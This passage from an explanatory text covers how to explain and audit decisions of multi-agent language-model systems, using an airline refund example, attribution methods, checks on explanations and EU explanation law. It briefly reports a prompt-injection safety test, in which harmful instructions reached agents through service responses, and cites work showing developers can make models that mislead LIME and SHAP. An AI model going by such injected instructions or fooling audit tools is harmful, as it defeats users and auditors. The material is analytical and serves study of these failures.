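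Such a list gives an engineer names for errors and things to look for. In the refund case, the planner's silence would count as weak checking. But a type of error that is common in failed runs may also be common in successful ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that, according to Cemri and colleagues, verification failures often appear even in successful runs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined how harmful instructions reached agents in a safety test. The instructions arrived through the responses of online services in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the test's labelled tasks, so the first figure reflects the makeup of the test more than any weakness in how agents treat those responses. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. An engineer who finds that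 the booking agent appears in most failed cases should likewise check how often it appears in all cases.

### Teams that learn without language

Researchers were dividing credit among learned agents long before those agents communicated in words. Suppose two of the airport's baggage carts meet at a narrow passage. If exactly one cart goes, a bag arrives on time and the payoff is 1. The payoff is 0 if both go, because they block each other, or if both wait, because nothing moves. In this case, cart 1 goes and cart 2 waits.

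Difference rewards, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 2001, replace one agent's action with a fixed default and measure how much the team's reward drops. Which cart gets all the credit depends on the default. If the default is to wait, cart 1 scores 1 and cart 2 scores 0. If the default is to go, the scores are reversed.

COMA, a method from 2018, compares the action with what the same agent might have done instead, weighted by its own policy:

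$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\, Q\big(s, (a', a_{-i})\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected payoff and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay fixed. If cart 1 goes half the time, it scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If cart 2 waits 90% of the time, it scores $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so cart 2 gets less credit for giving way the more reliably it does so.

Counterfactual continuation works in the same way, but uses sampled messages instead of a short list of actions. A rule checker that always read "health" narrowly would therefore get neither credit nor blame for that reading. The engineer would have to force a different message, as with any step that never varies.

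A third approach trains one value function per agent and combines them into a value for the team. The simplest version adds them up, but a sum cannot represent the two carts' payoffs. The payoff is 1 if exactly one cart goes and 0 if both or neither go. In a sum, the two outcomes where one cart goes would have to have the same total value as the other two, but the actual totals are 2 and 0. The best fit gives every combination a value of one half, which implies that neither cart's choice matters.

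A passenger or an airport manager could not use any of these numbers as an explanation. In 2025 Gyevnár and colleagues introduced AXIS, in which a language model queries a simulator of the team and then explains the behaviour in words. The queries can cover what would happen if an agent acted differently or were absent, and the model can follow up over several rounds. The researchers tested AXIS on driving scenarios with five language models. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the explanations as more correct than those from simpler methods. The explanations also helped the judge predict the vehicles' goals in most cases, but made little difference to how well it predicted their next actions.

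The ratings mainly show that the explanations were convincing, while the predictions are a better sign that they were true. Because AXIS uses a simulator, it relies less on guesswork than a model that reads only a log, provided that the simulator behaves like the real system. But the model still has to choose the right change to simulate. If it removes cart 2 from the passage, cart 1 gets through just the same, so cart 2 seems irrelevant. Cart 2's waiting proves essential only when the model simulates it entering the passage instead, because the carts then block each other.

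## Choosing a method and checking its explanation

Both the change to simulate and the method depend on the question. The table matches questions about the refused refund to methods. Its resource estimates are rough figures for yes-or-no outcomes, calculated from the airline examples in earlier sections.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Rough cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
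| Would the team refuse again? | Repeat the same request | A safe copy of the team | 100 runs for a rate within 10 points | Why it refuses |
| Did the sentence about the mother matter? | Delete it and rerun the whole team | A safe copy of the team | 200 runs to detect a 15-point gap | Which agent reacted to it |
| How much did each of two separate facts contribute to one call? | SHAP on every coalition | The prompt and the replies | 4 runs with token probabilities, about 800 without | What a small change would do, or anything outside that call |
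| Which of many words in one call should we test first? | LIME | The prompt and, ideally, reply probabilities | Dozens to hundreds of runs | How words act in combination |
| Which reasoning step mattered? | Resampling | The reasoning text and a way to continue it | 100 continuations per sentence | Steps the model would always take |
| Which message mattered? | Counterfactual continuation | A copy that can restart with no hidden state | About 500 continuations per message | The effect of a message that never varies |
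| Could we do without one of the three agents? | Agent ablation and Shapley values | A way to run partial teams | 800 runs | The value of a particular message |
| Did a change in training spread the habit? | Compare models from before and after it | Saved versions of the model | 200 runs, plus any retraining | Whether training caused this refusal |
| What do refusals have in common? | SHAP on a simple model fitted to labelled traces | Hundreds of past traces | No new runs | What caused any one refusal |
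| Did an agent break a rule? | Check every step against a list of rules | One trace | No new runs | Whether the mistake changed the outcome |

Repeating the request is a sensible first step. If the team refuses in only 3 of 100 runs, this customer was mostly unlucky, and scores for the words in the message would explain very little. If refusals are common, reading the trace takes almost no effort and suggests which message to replace.

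LIME and SHAP suit a single call with a few separable facts, or a summary of many runs. Chaduvula and colleagues add that scores for one step of an agent's run can be informative, but only together with the actions the agent could have chosen, the state it was in, and a way to connect that step to the rest of the run.

### Checks on the scores themselves

The easiest way to check an explanation from any method is to repeat the analysis with new random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws) and compare the rankings. The engineer also has to discard any stored replies, or the second analysis will reuse random results from the first. The explanation fails if a different part ranks first, or if the scores change by as much as the gaps between them. For the refund call, two analyses with 100 runs of each coalition would disagree about the top fact roughly one time in seven.

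The variation between reruns also sets a minimum for the differences that later checks can detect, because anything smaller could be noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after grouping numerical inputs into bins. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between reruns, so a user who compared one run from before with one from after could not have detected the effect of binning.

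Stable scores can still be wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got identical scores each time. TreeSHAP involves no random draws, so it would pass this stability check even if it described the model badly.

The next check is to insert a sentence that should not matter, such as "I'm writing this at my kitchen table", and score it along with the rest. If its score is close to those of the real facts, the analysis cannot separate them from noise. Inserting several such sentences shows the range of scores that chance can produce. Gold membership would be a poor choice because the language model might respond to it even though the airline's rules ignore it. If an inserted sentence keeps its high score in every rerun, the engineer should run the request many times with and without it. A real difference in refunds would mean that the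 explanation is right and the irrelevant sentence does affect the model's decisions.

Then the engineer can test whether the scores have the right total. For the refund call, SHAP's scores should total 0.70, the gap between a request with both facts and one with neither. Fresh runs are the best way to measure both ends of that gap. With 100 runs of each request, the gap has a standard error of 0.05, so a total of 0.75 is acceptable but 0.90 is not. A total of 0.90 might mean that the software deleted one fact at a time instead of running every coalition.

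Passing this check is weak evidence, because Kernel SHAP forces its scores to add up. LIME's scores don't have to add up, so the engineer can instead look at how well its linear model fits. But in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the fit stayed almost the same even when LIME's scores differed between conditions, so a good fit does not confirm a particular set of scores.

The same arithmetic can catch errors in the text that accompanies the scores. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, corrects a claim in its earlier draft that five features accounted for almost 75% of the total attribution; the share calculated from the stored SHAP scores was 67.4%.

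The fourth check is to change the removal rule. The engineer might delete the sentence about the mother in one analysis and replace it with a neutral sentence in another. Both versions represent a customer who never mentioned her, so the explanation fails the check if the ranking or a sign reverses. A reversal is less worrying when the two rules make different comparisons. For example, the refund program's two facts swapped places when the baseline changed, so an explanation should always state its baseline. For a missing message between agents, the engineer can compare a blank with a standard message.

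### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared directly. Most checked whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

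Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Two methods can score high on this measure and still rank features very differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features, an agreement of 0.8. But the rank correlation implies that they put only 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight in the same order, which could easily happen by chance. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. Results can be similar for text. *PLEX* (2025) introduces a method for explaining how language models classify text. On an emotion-detection task, its top word matched LIME's nearly 80% of the time, but the top three words overlapped by only about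 half.

The engineer should worry when the disagreement changes the conclusion, for example if the mother's illness appears to help the customer under one method and hurt the customer under the other. Smaller differences may be legitimate, since LIME and SHAP handle interactions differently. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because both tools delete words, and the mangled sentences could distort both results in the same way. Rerunning the request with a complete, rewritten sentence is a more independent comparison.

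Asking the model which facts mattered is another way to check an explanation, but a poor one. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested this with language models that classified financial records. The account given by one of them, Gemma-2-9B, agreed with SHAP on the direction of a feature's effect 50.0% of the time on average, and 57.2% when the model also had to give reasons. The paper suggests that models rely on what a feature's name implies. SHAP can also be wrong, so these figures do not show which account was wrong, but agreement this low means that the two cannot both be reliable.

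Scores may also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed in at least one of their top three SHAP features, and in 8.0% they shared none. An airline should therefore not reuse old scores after its supplier updates the language model, even if the decisions look the same. Explaining a simpler stand-in for the model carries the same risk.

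Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A better way to choose is to find a change for which the two explanations predict different results, then make that change and see which prediction is correct.

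### Predicting a change that nobody has tested

In the last and most demanding check, the engineer uses the explanation to predict the effect of a change that wasn't used to produce it, writes the prediction down, then makes the change and runs the system. LIME and SHAP scores may not be enough for this. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which tests explanations by altering features, found that both tools identified the top features correctly in most cases, but neither always captured the direction of the change.

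A score for the sentence about the mother also measures only the effect of removing that sentence. It doesn't predict how the system would respond to a request in which the passenger is the one in hospital. To predict that, the engineer has to put the explanation into words.

Suppose the engineer replaces the rule checker's verdict, continues the run, and concludes that the team refuses because the checker takes the insurance to cover only the passenger's own health. The team refuses the original request in 70% of runs. To test this explanation, the engineer writes three predictions about altered requests, then runs each altered request 100 times. All the results here are invented.

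| Change to the request | Predicted refusals | Observed refusals (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger, not the mother, is in hospital | 0% | 4% |
| The customer does not mention gold membership | 70% | 69% |
| A storm, not an illness, prevents the trip | 0% | 48% |

The result for the passenger's own illness supports the explanation, but the gold membership result adds little support, because anyone who assumed nothing would change would also have predicted it.

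The storm result contradicts the explanation. The team refused almost half the time, even though the insurance covers weather and a narrow reading of "health" has nothing to do with a storm. The standard error is five percentage points, so this is not chance. Perhaps the checker refuses whenever a reason needs interpreting, and the narrow reading of "health" is one example. If so, the team should rarely refuse a request that includes an official closure notice for the airport, which the engineer can test next.

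The original predictions were off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 30 for guessing that the rate always stays at 70%. An engineer who looked only at this comparison would keep the explanation and miss its failure. It is better to report every prediction, including the wrong ones.

These checks rely on nobody trying to defeat them. Slack and colleagues showed in another 2020 paper that developers can build a model that misleads LIME and SHAP. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Hwang and colleagues as further evidence that an adversary can manipulate SHAP. An auditor who has reason to distrust a developer should choose the test requests independently and run them on the system that customers use.

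### How people read the scores

An explanation can pass every check and still mislead its reader. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about two explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first explanation and against it in the second. The data scientist said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. Since the prediction was the same in both cases, the data scientist was judging the model by whether a chart looked sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against treating a plausible explanation as a faithful one.

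Experience with the tools does not seem to prevent such mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists poorly understood leading interpretability techniques and could not use them effectively to debug models. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people less able to notice and correct a model's mistakes. That study concerned models that people could inspect, not SHAP charts, and the extra detail may have distracted people rather than made them trust the models more. Both studies give reason to doubt that a chart of scores will help someone catch a bad decision.

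Günther and colleagues propose making the provider of an explanation responsible for attaching a card that states what a reader may conclude from it. Their examples include counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. A bank might refuse a 32-year-old a loan and tell her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34, she is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false even if the original explanation was correct.

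The card addresses this by giving the limits of the advice. In an example based on German credit data, the system advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The card adds that any larger amount also works, provided the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the result. Providers can make such statements only if they have tested or proved them. That is feasible for the small decision tree in this example, but for the airline's team an engineer could offer at most a rate from repeated runs.

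### What the law asks of an explanation

An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, told her it had given certain data about her equal weight. An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the firm had reached her score. A second court noted signs that the firm's information was also untrue, because it suggested her credit was very good.

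The case reached the EU Court of Justice as C-203/22. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes how legal scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people subject to such decisions have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system reached its result. The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data and be concise and intelligible.

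The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so the airline could not simply send the customer its trace. The Court also held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain, so the airline could not argue that a team of language models is too complicated. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must show them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

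For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. The Court did not discuss SHAP, but a chart of SHAP scores alone would probably not be enough, because it resembles the statement about equal weights and does not show customers how different data would have changed their result.

A tested prediction comes closer. Using the invented results, the airline could write: "Our system took your insurance to cover only your own illness. If you had been the patient, it would very probably have approved the refund." The explanation "Economy fares are not refundable" would fail because the team did not apply that principle. This part of the GDPR applies only if the decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. It is debatable whether a refused refund is significant enough.

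Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Annex III covers fields such as employment and education, not airline refunds, so this customer probably could not use this right. A job applicant whom the airline rejected using similar software might be able to.

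The date from which Article 86 applies is not entirely clear. Under the timetable as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the chapter containing Article 86 has no later date. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the amendment postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk. On its face, Article 86 already applies, but a company could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until then. The amended timetable does not mention Article 86, so a court may have to decide.

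Lawyers also disagree about whether the "main elements" of a decision include how much each feature counted. In *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian government, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) cite Hacker's view that the right generally does not cover this unless particular features are themselves main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues argue that the right does cover it, because the weights can reveal discrimination. Even on their reading, scores would supply only part of the explanation, because the person must also learn what role the system played, such as whether a member of staff reviewed its output, which SHAP does not measure.

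By May 2026, two cases concerning Article 86 had reached the EU Court of Justice, according to Smith (2026) in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*. Smith thought that neither could yet succeed on the basis of that article. EU Law Radar reports that one of them, C-245/25, concerns whether an expert's verification of the system's result is enough. Such a check might show that the airline was right to refuse, but the customer would still not know why it refused.
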